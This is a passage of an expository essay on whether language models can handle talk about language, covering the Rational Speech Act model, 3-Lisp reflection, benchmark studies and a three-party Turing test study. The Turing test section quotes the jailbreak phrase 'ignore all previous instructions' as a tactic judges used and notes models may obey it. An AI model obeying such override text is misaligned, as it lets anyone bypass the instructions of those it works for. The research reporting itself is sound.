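In the 1980s, other researchers proposed that the mind works more like a neural network, in which simple units add up weighted signals and learning adjusts the weights. Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn replied that a network can explain the connection between the two thoughts about John and Mary only if it implements a symbol system. That dispute continues, but it doesn't matter much for the limit claim, because both sides think that minds compute and engineers can build either kind of system out of the other.

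A more basic worry is that the theory is empty. Someone could describe a wall or a bucket of water as carrying out almost any computation, given a clever enough scheme for labelling the states of its molecules. Colombo describes two ways to avoid this. Some philosophers require the states of a computing system to represent something, while others require its parts to be organised in the right way to manipulate physical properties by a step-by-step procedure. On either account, the claim that the brain computes could turn out to be false, so it needs support from successful explanations in psychology and neuroscience.

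David Marr and Tomaso Poggio pointed out in 1976 that such explanations can answer three questions: what problem a system solves, what procedure it follows, and what physical mechanism carries it out. A shopkeeper and a till both add prices, but the shopkeeper may carry digits in base ten while the till works in binary, and the shopkeeper uses neurons while the till uses a chip. A model can therefore be right about what people compute but wrong about how they do it, or not cover how they do it at all. The limit claim is about what programs can do at all, so a model can count against it even if its procedure is quite different from ours.

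### A listener who reasons about a speaker

Suppose a teacher says that some of her students passed an exam. Most people will conclude that not all of them did, although "some" doesn't literally rule that out. The philosopher Paul Grice explained such inferences by assuming that speakers try to be truthful, informative and brief, so the teacher would have said "all" if all her students had passed.

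The *Rational Speech Act* model, or RSA, turns Grice's explanation into a calculation. Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021), in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, set out its three layers. A literal listener L₀ assumes only that the words are true. A speaker S₁ chooses words by their likely effect on L₀. A second listener L₁ works backwards from the words to what S₁ probably meant:

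L₀(s | u) ∝ P(s) × ⟦u⟧(s)

S₁(u | s) ∝ exp(α × [log L₀(s | u) − C(u)])

L₁(s | u) ∝ P(s) × S₁(u | s)

Here s is a state of the world and u is an utterance. P(s) is the probability of the state before anyone speaks, and ⟦u⟧(s) is 1 if the utterance is true in that state and 0 if it is false. C(u) is a penalty on the utterance, based for example on its length. The number α measures how consistently the speaker picks the best option. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the last step is always to scale the results so that they add up to 1.

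Suppose there are two equally likely states, "all passed" and "some but not all passed", and two utterances, "some" and "all", each with a cost term of zero. When α is 1, the exponential and the logarithm cancel, and the speaker chooses each word in proportion to the probability that the listener would give to the true state after hearing it.

- L₀ hears "some", which is true in both states, and gives "not all" a probability of 1/2.
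- If all passed, "all" would give L₀ the right answer with probability 1 and "some" with probability 1/2. S₁ therefore says "all" two-thirds of the time and "some" one-third. If not all passed, S₁ can only say "some".
- L₁ hears "some" and compares a chance of 1 with a chance of 1/3. The probability of "not all" is 1/(1 + 1/3) = 3/4.
- A speaker S₂ who expects to be talking to L₁ says "some" only one time in five when all have passed, so the next listener, L₂, gives "not all" a probability of 1/(1 + 1/5) = 5/6.

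The calculation can be repeated to any depth, and the same few lines of code compute every level. *A Rate-Distortion view of human pragmatic reasoning* (2020) defines a speaker and a listener at each level, and the limit they approach. In the exam example, listener Lₙ assigns "not all" a probability of (2n + 1)/(2n + 2), which approaches 1 as n grows.

People don't need so many levels to be confident. If α is 4 instead of 1, L₁ already gives "not all" a probability of 17/18, which is exactly what L₈ gives when α is 1. Making the speaker more consistent by raising α has much the same effect as adding levels, so researchers have trouble estimating both α and the number of levels from people's answers. Scontras and colleagues stress that RSA is meant to describe what people compute, not how they process language, so a good fit wouldn't show that anyone goes through these steps.

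The inference also depends on what the speaker knows. Someone who sees crumbs on a plate but hasn't looked in the pizza box may report that John ate some of the pizza. She can't tell whether he ate all of it, so her "some" is weak evidence that he didn't. *Knowledge and Implicature* (Goodman and Stuhlmüller, 2013) added the speaker's knowledge to the model, and its experiments confirmed that people conclude "not all" less often when the speaker has seen less.

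### How well the model fits people

The first test of RSA, *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games* (2012), used a simpler game. Frank and Goodman showed people three objects that varied in two respects, such as a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. If a speaker says "blue", the model, with flat priors and α at 1, gives the blue square a probability of 0.6 and the blue circle 0.4, because a speaker who meant the circle could have said "circle".

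Frank and Goodman recruited 745 people online and divided them into three groups. The 206 speakers bet on which word someone would use for a given object. The 263 listeners heard a word and bet on which object it meant. The remaining 276 learned only that someone had used an unknown word. Their bets measured how much each object stood out, which the model used as P(s). The model's predictions correlated with the average bets at 0.98 for speakers and 0.99 for listeners.

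These figures make the model look better than it is. When someone says "green" and only one object is green, anybody who knows the word will choose correctly. Excluding the cases in which the model predicted 0 or 100 per cent lowered the correlation for listeners to 0.87. Sikos, Venhuizen and colleagues (2021), in *Reevaluating pragmatic reasoning in language games*, calculated that reasoning about the speaker could pick out a single object in only about 17 per cent of the original items.

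A larger version of the experiment had 24 conditions and kept data from 3,374 people. RSA's predictions again had a correlation of 0.87 with listeners' choices, but a simple rival model did at least as well. This model, the literal listener, combines the meaning of the word with how much each object stands out. Speakers behaved much as RSA predicts. When describing a blue mitt next to a blue boot and a green boot, 94 per cent chose "mitt" over "blue". Listeners rarely used this tendency to work out which object a speaker meant.

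Each person played only one round, for 33 cents, and most took only seconds to choose, so the results may not generalise well to ordinary conversation. They still weaken the evidence that listeners reason as L₁ does. But the constructive reply requires only a program that can draw the inference, and in this game the program did so more reliably than people.

### What "interesting" means

RSA can also handle remarks that are not literally true. If someone complains that a coffee cost a million dollars, the listener in the model considers which question the speaker is answering. Since no coffee costs that much, she is probably expressing how she feels about the price rather than reporting it. The listener concludes that the coffee was expensive and that the speaker is annoyed.

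Modelling Ana's remark that the soup is "interesting" requires a different extension. Erica Yoon and colleagues gave the speaker two goals, to inform the listener and to make the listener feel good, and a number between 0 and 1 that sets the balance between them. Scontras and colleagues explain that a listener who knows either the truth or the speaker's balance can then infer the other. Ben has tasted the soup, so he can tell that Ana is being kind, while a guest who hasn't tasted it but knows that Ana is kind can tell that the soup is bad.

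In further versions, the listener is uncertain what a word means to the speaker and infers this along with everything else. This is close to Ben's remark that "interesting" is Ana's word for "bad", because the program draws a conclusion about her use of the word as well as about the soup. The program can't produce that remark, though, because "that's your word for bad" isn't on its list of utterances.

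### Programs that refer to themselves

A program can also be about itself. The following instruction shows the basic trick:

Print the following phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who obeys the instruction prints all of it, including the quoted part. The instruction first uses the phrase as a command and then mentions it as a quotation. Programmers use the same plan in many languages to write programs that take no input and print their own source code. Douglas Hofstadter named them *quines*, after the philosopher W. V. Quine, whose version of the liar sentence works the same way.

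Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 that printing is only one example. In modern terms, take any program P that accepts two inputs, the text of some program and some further data. Kleene's *recursion theorem* states that there is a program E that does to its own text whatever P does to the text it receives:

E(y) = P(text of E, y) for every input y.

This means that a programmer can write "get my own text" as a step in any program. The program can then count its own instructions, compare itself with another program, or simulate what it would do with a different input. A program can therefore refer to itself, but it cannot answer every question about itself, because Turing's proof about halting also applies to programs that examine their own text.

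If a quine alters its copy of itself, it still runs exactly as before. In *Procedural Reflection in Programming Languages*, the computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith (1982; not the Barry Smith who wrote with Landgrebe) designed a language, 3-Lisp, in which such alterations change how the program runs. 3-Lisp belongs to the Lisp family, in which programs have the same form as the data they work on.

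Computers often run programs through an *interpreter*, another program that reads instructions and carries them out. An interpreter for a language can be written in that same language, and it then needs an interpreter too. In 3-Lisp, every interpreter is a 3-Lisp program with another interpreter above it, so in principle they form an infinite tower.

A 3-Lisp program can include *reflective procedures*, which run one level above the program that calls them, inside its interpreter. There, a reflective procedure can read the state of the calculation below as ordinary data, including which instruction the program has reached, what each name in it stands for, and what remains to be done. If a calculation tries to use the name "rate" before it has a value, in most languages the program would stop with an error message. A reflective procedure could supply a value and let the calculation continue,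 or change how the interpreter treats such names from then on. It could also call a second reflective procedure, which would examine the first from one level higher.

No computer can run infinitely many interpreters, but an ordinary program can stand in for the levels that no procedure has reached, because they all behave in the same standard way. The program creates a new level only when a procedure moves up to it. *The Mystery of the Tower Revealed* (Wand and Friedman, 1988) describes the whole tower without assuming reflection. The apparent regress therefore ends in ordinary computation, much as the regress of rules for applying rules ends in circuits or habits.

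3-Lisp is a counterexample to the idea that a machine must be stuck at the level where it started. A 3-Lisp program can always go up another level, but what happens at each level is the same kind of thing, the running of a 3-Lisp program. A person can still discuss the whole tower of levels from outside, as they can with an endless sequence of formal systems in which each system adds a statement that the previous one is consistent.

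### Who chooses the levels

Ada Lovelace, writing in the 1840s about Charles Babbage's planned Analytical Engine, thought that a computing machine could only do what its instructions told it to do. One can object to RSA and 3-Lisp on similar grounds, because Smith decided what the levels of 3-Lisp would be, and the designers of an RSA model decide which states, utterances and goals it contains. Speakers don't work from such a list. After Ana tells Ben to stop turning dinner into a vocabulary lesson, he asks whether that is a rule or a joke, and nobody gave him those options in advance.

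RSA's results depend heavily on the designer's choices. Suppose the teacher could also say "some but not all", at no extra cost. When not all have passed, S₁ now has a better option than "some", so it says "some" only one-third of the time. It says "some" equally often when all have passed, so on hearing the word L₁ gives "not all" a probability of 1/2, and the inference disappears. Making the longer phrase costly restores part of the inference, but the designer then has to choose the cost. Scontras and colleagues describe the choice of alternatives as an open problem with no agreed best practice.

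The history of RSA also supports the complaint. In one experiment, people read that John threw 15 marbles into a pool and that Kevin, who was watching, said some of them sank. Marbles almost always sink. If the prior probability that all of them would sink is 99 per cent, the basic model with α at 1 gives a probability of only about 2 per cent that some floated, even after Kevin's remark. Yet people concluded that some had floated. Judith Degen and colleagues then added the possibility that the situation was an odd one in which marbles can float. Other researchers added politeness and exaggeration. Each time, a person noticed that something was missing and gave the model a new kind of thing to reason about.

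Language models can take over some of this work. In *(RSA)^2* (2025), a program interprets what a character says in a short scenario. It cuts the text off just before the character speaks and has a language model continue it 50 times, so nobody has to list what the character might have said instead. The language model also estimates how likely each alternative was and how a listener would interpret it. The program uses these estimates to work out what the character meant, taking into account the speaker's rhetorical strategy, such as irony.

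The same combination can produce speech. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) describes a system in which a language model proposes several utterances and then estimates, in separate steps, how well each one fits the context. The system picks one at random, weighted by fit. The paper reports that human judges preferred an agent with a single step of RSA's reasoning to versions without it.

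RSA normally assumes that speakers are cooperative, but *A Cognitively Grounded Bayesian Framework for Misinformation Susceptibility* (2026) lets the speaker be honest or deceptive. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) applies the politeness model to language models to measure how they balance being informative against being kind, and how training changes that balance.

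These systems answer the complaint about utterances fairly well, since nobody wrote the 50 alternatives by hand. They don't fully answer the complaint about levels, because the designers still decided that the program should consider rhetorical strategies, or that a speaker might be deceptive, and how many steps of reasoning it should take. If Ben asked one of these programs whether its last answer was a rule or a joke, nothing in the RSA part would make it start reasoning about that question.

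RSA partly explains how people invent new uses of words. In some experiments, two people repeatedly describe abstract shapes for each other to identify. Their descriptions soon shrink to short names that only the two of them would understand. Robert Hawkins and colleagues modelled this with speakers and listeners who keep revising their beliefs about what words mean to their partner. The model can settle on a convention that its designers did not choose, although they did decide that it would learn conventions.

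Fixing a program's rules in advance does not mean fixing everything it will do. The finite text of 3-Lisp defines an endless series of levels. People also start with a brain and an upbringing they did not choose, and nobody concludes from this that they can't say anything new. These programs lack a general way to decide when to step back and which feature of the conversation to consider. Ben could have discussed the soup, Ana's tone, the word "interesting" or his own bad manners, or he could have kept quiet. A 3-Lisp program moves up a level when it reaches a reflective procedure, and RSA climbs as many levels as its settings require.

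Nobody has a good theory of how people make this choice either, so the gap in the programs doesn't prove that the ability isn't mechanical. A language model on its own works differently, because no one gives it a list of levels. It can follow any remark with a remark about that remark, and researchers can test whether it does so sensibly.

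## Experiments on whether language models can handle talk about language

If the meta-level argument is right, there should be some remark about language that people can follow and a language model cannot. Researchers have looked for such remarks by asking models to judge sentences that refer to themselves, analyse new sentences, apply the grammar of invented languages and pass as human in conversation. Many of the models they tested are now out of date, and some of the failures they found have little to do with stepping back from what someone has said.

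### Sentences about themselves

*I am a Strange Dataset* (Thrush, Moore and colleagues, 2024) tested models on sentences that describe themselves, like "This sentence has five words". Four experts wrote 200 test items, each with an unfinished sentence and two endings of equal length. One ending makes the finished sentence true. The other is a trap that would be right only if the sentence described just its unfinished part.

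One item begins "The penultimate word in this sentence is". The correct ending is "is", which gives "The penultimate word in this sentence is is". The answer "sentence" is tempting because it is the second-to-last word of the unfinished sentence, but adding it at the end makes "is" second to last, so the statement is false. Anyone who understands this has also grasped the difference between use and mention, since the completed sentence uses the first "is" as its verb and mentions the second.

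The experimenters tested the models in two ways. In one, they compared the probabilities a model gave to the two endings. In the other, they showed it finished sentences and asked whether each was true, so a model that always answered "true" would score 50 per cent. GPT-4 did best, scoring 59 to 66 per cent depending on the instructions and the scoring method, and most other models were close to 50. The experimenters could use only the second kind of test on GPT-4, because OpenAI did not give outsiders the probabilities needed for the first.

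Online workers with no special training scored 89 or 93 per cent, depending on the scoring method. These figures slightly overstate people's ability, because the workers had to pass a five-question qualifying test and up to ten of them judged each statement. The score therefore measures how often the group leaned towards the right answer, and one worker alone would probably have done worse. The gap between the workers and GPT-4 was still large, but GPT-4's scores date from January 2024 and are now out of date.

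Thrush and colleagues also tested whether self-reference made the items hard. For 95 items, they wrote a version that replaced "this sentence" with "the following sentence" and put the original sentence after it. The new version needs nearly the same counting, but the statement to be judged is no longer about itself. Most models still scored near chance. GPT-4 improved by 1 to 12 percentage points, and only the largest gain was clearly outside the margin of error.

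One item shows why the change helped so little. It begins "Out out of of all all the the words words" and says that all of its words are repeated, but the last two words, "are repeated", appear only once. GPT-4 missed this both when the sentence was about itself and when it was about the next sentence. Another item correctly says that the digit "1" appears in it "exactly 1 plus one times", since the digit appears twice. GPT-4 gave the right answer, but it got there by counting the digit once and the word "one" once.

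The models mostly failed at counting and locating words. If the meta-level argument is right, errors should instead arise because one remark is about another, and get worse as more remarks are added. A direct test would keep adding remarks about remarks, as Ana and Ben did over the soup, and count how many levels a person or a model could follow.

### Letters that a model does not see

Part of the trouble with counting comes from the way models receive text. Software first splits the text into tokens and replaces each with a number, which doesn't show how many letters the token has. Someone who had learned English entirely by ear would have a similar problem if asked how many letters there are in "knight". Counting words is also harder, because one word may be several tokens. Readers can see the letters in a word, but a model has to work them out. It can learn spellings from texts that discuss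 them, and it can write a word out letter by letter before counting.

The scores fit this explanation fairly well. The models that Thrush and colleagues tested averaged about 52 per cent accuracy on items about letters and other parts of words, and about 61 per cent on items about whether a sentence contained something, such as a verb. But tokens can't fully explain the scores, since the models did worst on items about the position of words, at 48 per cent.

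Better evidence comes from linguistics olympiads, contests in which school students work out the grammar of an unfamiliar language from a few translated sentences. *UNVEILING* (Choudhary, Srivatsa and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on 629 such problems in 41 little-documented languages. The newest models, such as GPT-4o, were from 2024. One puzzle is about Bangime, a language of Mali with no known relatives. Solvers see translations of "We hear you", "We hit the bird" and three other sentences, and must translate "We hear the bird". Comparing the examples shows that the verb comes last and takes a prefix when the subject is "we".

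Most of the models solved every Bangime problem except the one that depended on the prefix. Across the whole collection, the models had trouble when they had to take words apart. Every model solved all of a puzzle that didn't require this, in Engenni, a language of Nigeria. None solved more than one problem in a puzzle about Ayutla Mixe, a Mexican language whose verbs carry several prefixes and suffixes. When Choudhary and colleagues marked the boundaries inside the words and gave the models the puzzles again, the better models improved.

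Marking the boundaries solves part of the problem, so it would presumably help students too. But a tokeniser built mainly for widely used languages often cuts an unfamiliar word in the wrong places, which can hide the pattern the solver needs. The failures therefore show a weakness in the systems as built, though a machine might still be able to do the reasoning if it received the words in a better form.

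### Analysing a sentence nobody has analysed before

A correct answer can also mislead, because the model may be repeating what people have already written about language. Its training texts include grammar books, linguistics papers and arguments between language learners on internet forums. Beguš, Dabkowski and Rhodes (2023) dealt with this in *Large linguistic models* by writing new material. A later version of their study covers o1, a 2024 OpenAI model that works through a problem step by step before answering.

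They ran four experiments with 30 items each. In the first, they asked each model whether a sentence was ambiguous and had it draw a tree diagram for each reading. "Eliza wanted her cast out" can mean that she wanted a plaster cast removed, or that she wanted some woman expelled. GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and o1 all classified it as ambiguous. Every sentence in the experiment was ambiguous, so a model could get this part right by always answering yes. The diagrams were much harder. In the first reading, "her cast" is a unit and "out" describes it. In the second, "her" is the person and "cast out" is what happens to her. Only o1 drew both structures correctly, apart from a few odd labels.

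Another experiment was about recursion, in which a phrase contains a smaller phrase of the same kind, as "Eliza's brother's dog" contains "Eliza's brother". The models had to name the type of recursion, draw it, and add one more layer. The experiment on sounds used 30 invented languages of 40 words each. A model had to find which sound changes, what it changes into, and where. For example, a "p" might become a "b" whenever it is between two vowels.

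Three graduate students in linguistics marked every answer right or wrong, and the majority decided. Beguš and colleagues report that o1 did far better than the other three models at drawing trees and finding the sound rules, though it was often far from perfect. They suspect that its step-by-step reasoning made the difference, but the experiment can't confirm this because o1 also differed from the other models in other ways.

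Because the test items were new, o1 could not have memorised the answers. It may still have learned the *method* from textbooks, and Beguš and colleagues chose a well-known theory of grammar partly because it was likely to be in the training data. But linguistics students learn the method from textbooks too. The limit claim depends on whether a model can apply the method to unfamiliar sentences, which o1 often did successfully.

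### Explaining a rule and following it

Explaining a rule and following it are different abilities, and a test of one can mislead us about the other. Wittgenstein's pupil could recite the rule "add 2" perfectly and still write 1004 after 1000. It is more common to follow a rule without being able to explain it. Schneider and Anastasopoulos point out that five-year-olds form regular plurals correctly without knowing what a noun is.

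In *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages*, Arčon, Klemen and colleagues (2026) tested language models' explicit knowledge by turning a reference database of 192 grammatical features into multiple-choice questions about 2,660 languages. One question asks whether a language has the same word for "hand" and "arm". Another asks whether it has a small, moderately small, average, moderately large or large number of consonants.

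GPT-4o, the best of three models, was right 37 per cent of the time. Guessing at random would have scored 23 per cent, and always choosing the most common answer to each question, regardless of the language, would have scored 54 per cent. GPT-4o's accuracy was 70 per cent for English but 31 per cent for Barasano, a language with little presence online. In a sample of 100 languages, a language's online resources strongly predicted accuracy.

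This mostly tests reference knowledge. Few linguists could answer questions about Barasano without looking up the answers, and most English speakers don't know whether English has a moderately large number of consonants. GPT-4o writes fluent English but makes mistakes about English grammar, much like an ordinary speaker who never studied grammar. The instructions also told the models to choose an option without explaining, so they could not work out an answer in writing as o1 did.

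Models' explicit judgements can also be unstable. Schneider and Anastasopoulos describe an experiment in which models judged whether sentences were grammatical. The questions and the sentences were each in one of five languages, and the language of the question considerably affected the answers. A person who speaks both German and Korean should give the same verdict on a German sentence whether asked in German or Korean.

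#### Measuring what a model does without asking it

Some researchers avoid asking models for their opinions. They compare the probabilities a model gives to a correct sentence and to a faulty version of it, on the theory that a model that has learned the grammar will find the correct one more probable. They usually measure *surprisal*:

S(w) = −log₂ P(w | the words before it).

A word with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3, and a word with a probability of 1/1,024 has a surprisal of 10.

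*Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (Leivada, Montero and colleagues, 2025) tests whether surprisal measures grammar. It starts with 50 ordinary sentences, such as "John was craving a glass of cold water", and changes the ending in four ways. "Cold beer" is fine but less common. "Water cold" breaks a rule of English grammar. "Cold tears" is grammatical but a strange thing to crave, and "cold laptops" makes no sense.

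If surprisal measured grammar, ungrammatical endings such as "water cold" should have been the most surprising. Across eight models, the strange endings were about as surprising as the ungrammatical ones, and the nonsensical endings were more surprising than either. Leivada and colleagues conclude that probabilities alone can't show that a model has learned the rules. But they also can't show that it hasn't, because a model that predicts English well should give a very low probability to "a glass of laptops", whatever it has learned about word order.

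#### Applying a rule in an unfamiliar language

A more direct method is to state a rule and see whether the model can apply it. Taguchi and Sproat (2025), in *Creating ConLangs to Probe the Metalinguistic Grammatical Knowledge of LLMs*, did this with constructed languages, or "conlangs". They designed nine grammars, eight loosely modelled on real languages and one combining very rare features. Models had to rearrange 45 English sentences to fit each grammar and mark the words for features such as case and tense. In a grammar that puts the verb first, "the cat caught the fish" becomes "caught the cat the fish".

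The error rate combined mistakes in word order with mistakes in marking. Given a summary of the grammar and four worked examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with an average error rate of about 15 per cent, compared with about 35 per cent for GPT-5 and about 68 per cent for the much smaller GPT-4o-mini. Without the summary and examples, Gemini's rate was 54 per cent. Some of this improvement probably came from matching the answer key's notation. For "The children played in the park", Gemini already put the main words in the right order without examples, but wrote "third" and "active" where the answer key used different abbreviations.

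The models did much worse with unusual grammars. Their average error rate was 28 per cent for the grammar modelled on Welsh and 85 per cent for the one that combined rare features. Taguchi and Sproat note that, in principle, a rare word order is no harder to produce than a common one for anyone who knows what a subject, a verb and an object are. The models' difficulty with rare orders suggests that they rely partly on patterns in their training data. However, the hardest grammar also required more grammatical marking, and people might find unfamiliar orders harder too. Each score also comes from a single run.

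Yang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *LINGGYM*, measured how much a written explanation helps. They took 19,612 example sentences from grammar books for 18 little-studied languages, removed a word from each, and offered four choices. The best model, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, scored as follows:

| What the model received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The sentence alone | 40% |
| The sentence and a word-by-word gloss | 48% |
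| The same, with the grammar book's explanation | 66% |
| The same, with an English translation | 81% |

The explanation added about 17 percentage points, which is good evidence that the model could use a description of a rule to choose a word. The last gain is harder to interpret, because a translation may reveal the meaning of the missing word. The first row also needs explaining, since guessing would score 25 per cent. Yang and colleagues suspect that the models were trained on some of these grammar books, because they are freely available online.

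The mistakes were often about form. In Ulwa, a language of Papua New Guinea, the model chose *maweka* for "also" when the sentence needed *moweka*. It also treated dense grammatical abbreviations as if they were meaningless. Yang and colleagues think explaining the abbreviations might fix this. The results suggest that models can follow stated rules in languages they barely know, but much less reliably than they write English.

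### What an ordinary speaker would understand

People also discuss language when a word's dictionary meaning doesn't settle a practical question. If a sign bans vehicles from a park, for example, someone may have to decide whether a wheelchair counts. Courts often face such questions. Schneider and Anastasopoulos discuss a case about a contractor whose insurance covered his "landscaping" work. He installed an in-ground trampoline in a family's garden, and a child was injured on it. The insurer's liability depended on whether installing the trampoline was landscaping.

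Some American judges have considered asking chatbots what a word means to ordinary speakers. Schneider and Anastasopoulos report that in recent experiments with such questions, the leading models' answers correlated somewhat with people's judgements and depended less on the question's wording than smaller models' answers did. But the leading models sometimes gave an implausible answer when they had to say yes or no. Schneider and Anastasopoulos would use models at most to suggest arguments on both sides for a human judge to assess.

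Language learners ask similar questions on internet forums, for example whether to write "in", "on" or "at" before a date. Human evaluators compared GPT-3's answers with those of forum users. They found GPT-3's answers very fluent and often accurate, but in some cases less accurate than the users' highest-rated answers. GPT-3 could therefore already take part in ordinary talk about language, though its fluency might keep readers from noticing its mistakes.

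### Turing's game with real judges

All of these tests use questions written in advance. In Turing's game, the interrogator can ask anything and then question the answer. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran a version close to Turing's. A judge spent up to five minutes exchanging typed messages with a person and a machine at the same time, on a split screen, and then decided which was the person. Jones and Bergen ran the experiment with 126 students, repeated it with 158 people recruited online, and analysed 1,023 games.

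Some models received only a basic prompt, which told them to convince the judge they were human and gave them the rules and some recent news. Others also received a *persona prompt* telling them to play a shy young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen chose this persona after trying five prompts on seven models. They also included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. The table gives the percentage of games in which the judge took the machine for the person.

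| Machine | Students | Online group | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1, basic prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

If judges could not tell a machine from a person, the machine would score 50 per cent. With the persona, GPT-4.5 scored significantly higher in both groups, so judges took it for the human more often than they chose the actual human. In an earlier and easier version of the test by Jones and Bergen, where the judge talked to only one partner, people took GPT-4 for a human 54 per cent of the time. When other researchers had tried the three-person game with older models, judges identified the machine more than 90 per cent of the time.

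Jones and Bergen included ELIZA because judges who guessed at random would also produce a score of 50 per cent. Judges spotted ELIZA in 77 per cent of games, so they were not all guessing, but they were not very careful either. One judge said of the real person, "I hope a real human wouldn't be this hostile", and was 87 per cent confident that ELIZA was the human.

Turing predicted that judges would be right no more than 70 per cent of the time after five minutes. With the persona, judges were right in only 27 per cent of GPT-4.5's games, well below that limit. With the basic prompt, they were right in 64 per cent of its games overall, but in 72 per cent among the students, just over Turing's figure.

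The persona's large effect is a fair reason not to treat the result as a measure of general intelligence. A shy young person who writes in slang can give short answers without seeming suspicious, which leaves little room for mistakes, and Jones and Bergen picked the role because it worked. But the prompt contained no answers to the judge's questions, so GPT-4.5 had to keep up the role in an unscripted conversation. This is close to what Turing asked of the man in his game who pretends to be a woman.

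The conversations are a better reason for caution, because they hardly resemble Turing's imagined examination about the sonnet. A typical game had eight messages in just over four minutes. Judges made small talk in 61 per cent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. When they explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned style, such as a typo.

Judges were most accurate when they instead said something bizarre to see how the other side would react, or used a *jailbreak*, a message meant to override a model's instructions, such as "ignore all previous instructions". A jailbreak is a remark about the rules of the conversation, which a person will probably find funny or puzzling but a model may obey. This result comes closest to supporting the meta-level argument, because the machines were easiest to identify when the judge departed from ordinary conversation.

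However, this support is weak, because judges used these tactics in few games and those who thought of them may have been better at spotting machines anyway. A model that obeys "ignore all previous instructions" has also understood a remark about its instructions. It mistakenly treats the remark as a command, when a person in its place would treat it as a joke or a trick, and developers can train a model to respond differently.

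## What "intelligence" means in ordinary use and what IQ tests measure

An opinion poll is good evidence of what people mean by "intelligent", although Turing thought it absurd to use one to decide whether machines think. This evidence matters because the claim that "smarter than us" is vague is partly about what a word means. If people use "intelligent" for several different things, "smarter than us" may have no definite meaning until someone chooses one of them. IQ tests seem to offer a ready-made choice because they produce a number.

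### What people call intelligent

*People's Conceptions of Intelligence* (Sternberg, 1980) reports three experiments by the psychologist Robert Sternberg and his colleagues, who published them in a journal the next year. They asked people in a college library, at a supermarket and in a railway station to list things that intelligent or unintelligent people do. Experts on intelligence and other members of the public then rated the items.

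In *Implicit Theories of Intelligence, Creativity, and Wisdom*, Sternberg (1985) reports that the public's ratings fell into three groups, which he calls practical problem-solving, verbal ability and social competence. Problem-solving included reasoning logically and seeing all aspects of a problem, and verbal ability included conversing well. Social competence included admitting mistakes and accepting other people for what they are. The experts' ratings showed a similar pattern.

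No IQ test measures whether people admit their mistakes, so the ordinary notion of intelligence is broader than what the tests cover. The two are still related. Some participants in the experiments also took an IQ test, and those who described themselves as more like the ideal intelligent person tended to score higher.

In a later study, 285 professors of art, business, philosophy and physics rated how well various behaviours fitted an ideally intelligent, creative or wise person in their own field. Thirty residents of New Haven did the same for people in general. Raters within each group agreed closely. Every group except the philosophers saw intelligence and wisdom as the most closely related pair. Only about 36 per cent of the professors who received the questionnaire returned it, so those with unusual views may be missing.

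Sternberg warned that this agreement was limited to one culture. *Street Smarts* (Curry, 2021) collects evidence from other cultures. The Chewa people of Zambia count obedience and cooperation as central to intelligence. The Luo people of Kenya have four words for it, which cover knowledge, respect, practical skill and initiative. According to *On Human Intelligence*, a study of Taiwanese Chinese views found five factors, including knowing when *not* to show one's intelligence.

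Curry describes a study in Usenge, a village in Kenya where more than 95 per cent of children have illnesses caused by parasites. Sternberg and Elena Grigorenko tested how well the children knew the local herbal medicines. Those who knew more about the medicines tended to do worse on a test of vocabulary in English, the language of their school. Many families there place little value on formal schooling, and some people won't take a bookish child as an apprentice. The result shows that two communities could rank the same children in opposite orders and both call it a ranking by intelligence. It doesn't show that the two abilities conflict, because a child who spends more time on one subject has less time for the other.

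Curry concludes that to call someone intelligent is to say they are better than most at solving intellectual problems that the speaker thinks worth solving. On this view, "smarter than us" is incomplete in the same way as "to the left". Whether a church is to the left depends on where the viewer is standing, but once we know that, the question has a definite answer. This supports a milder form of the vagueness claim, that the phrase is relative, but not Kevin Kelly's view that it is meaningless.

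### What researchers call intelligent

Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025), in *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, surveyed 303 researchers in fields such as language technology, machine learning, linguistics and neuroscience. They asked which of ten criteria mattered to each person's use of the word "intelligence". The most common choice, at 86 per cent, was generalisation, meaning success with new types of data and situations. Adaptability and reasoning followed at 83 per cent each, while only 23 per cent chose being situated in a physical environment.

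Just 29 per cent agreed that current systems based on language models were intelligent. The researchers volunteered after seeing the survey on social media or a mailing list, and the figure reflects their views between November 2024 and January 2025. The agreement on criteria held across fields and career stages. For each of the three most popular criteria, between 54 and 59 per cent said that the systems lacked it. Many of these researchers therefore seem to have disagreed about what the machines could do, or about what counts as reasoning, more than about which abilities the word "intelligent" covers.

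Written definitions vary more. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) lists 18 from dictionaries and other collective sources, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. The psychologist Edwin Boring's definition is "Intelligence is what is measured by intelligence tests." Legg and Hutter think many of the other definitions differ from each other only in wording. They extract a common core, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, which they had expressed as a formula in earlier work.

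*Defining and Explorting the Intelligence Space* (2023) argues that the definitions don't all describe the same thing. It separates acting sensibly in the moment, improving through learning over a lifetime, and a much fuller list that includes language, feelings and social life. These differences affect which machines count as intelligent. A chatbot that solves hard problems but is no longer being trained fits Marvin Minsky's definition, "the ability to solve hard problems", but seems not to fit Roger Schank's, "getting better over time".

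Definitions based on goals also include some surprising cases. The AI researcher James Albus defined intelligence as acting in ways that make success more likely in an uncertain environment. Frasca-Spada, in *Stream-of-consciousness thoughts on language and AI*, notes that moths which eat holes in Kashmiri embroidery would count as intelligent under this definition. She likes its modesty, but suspects that it leaves out whatever produced the embroidery.

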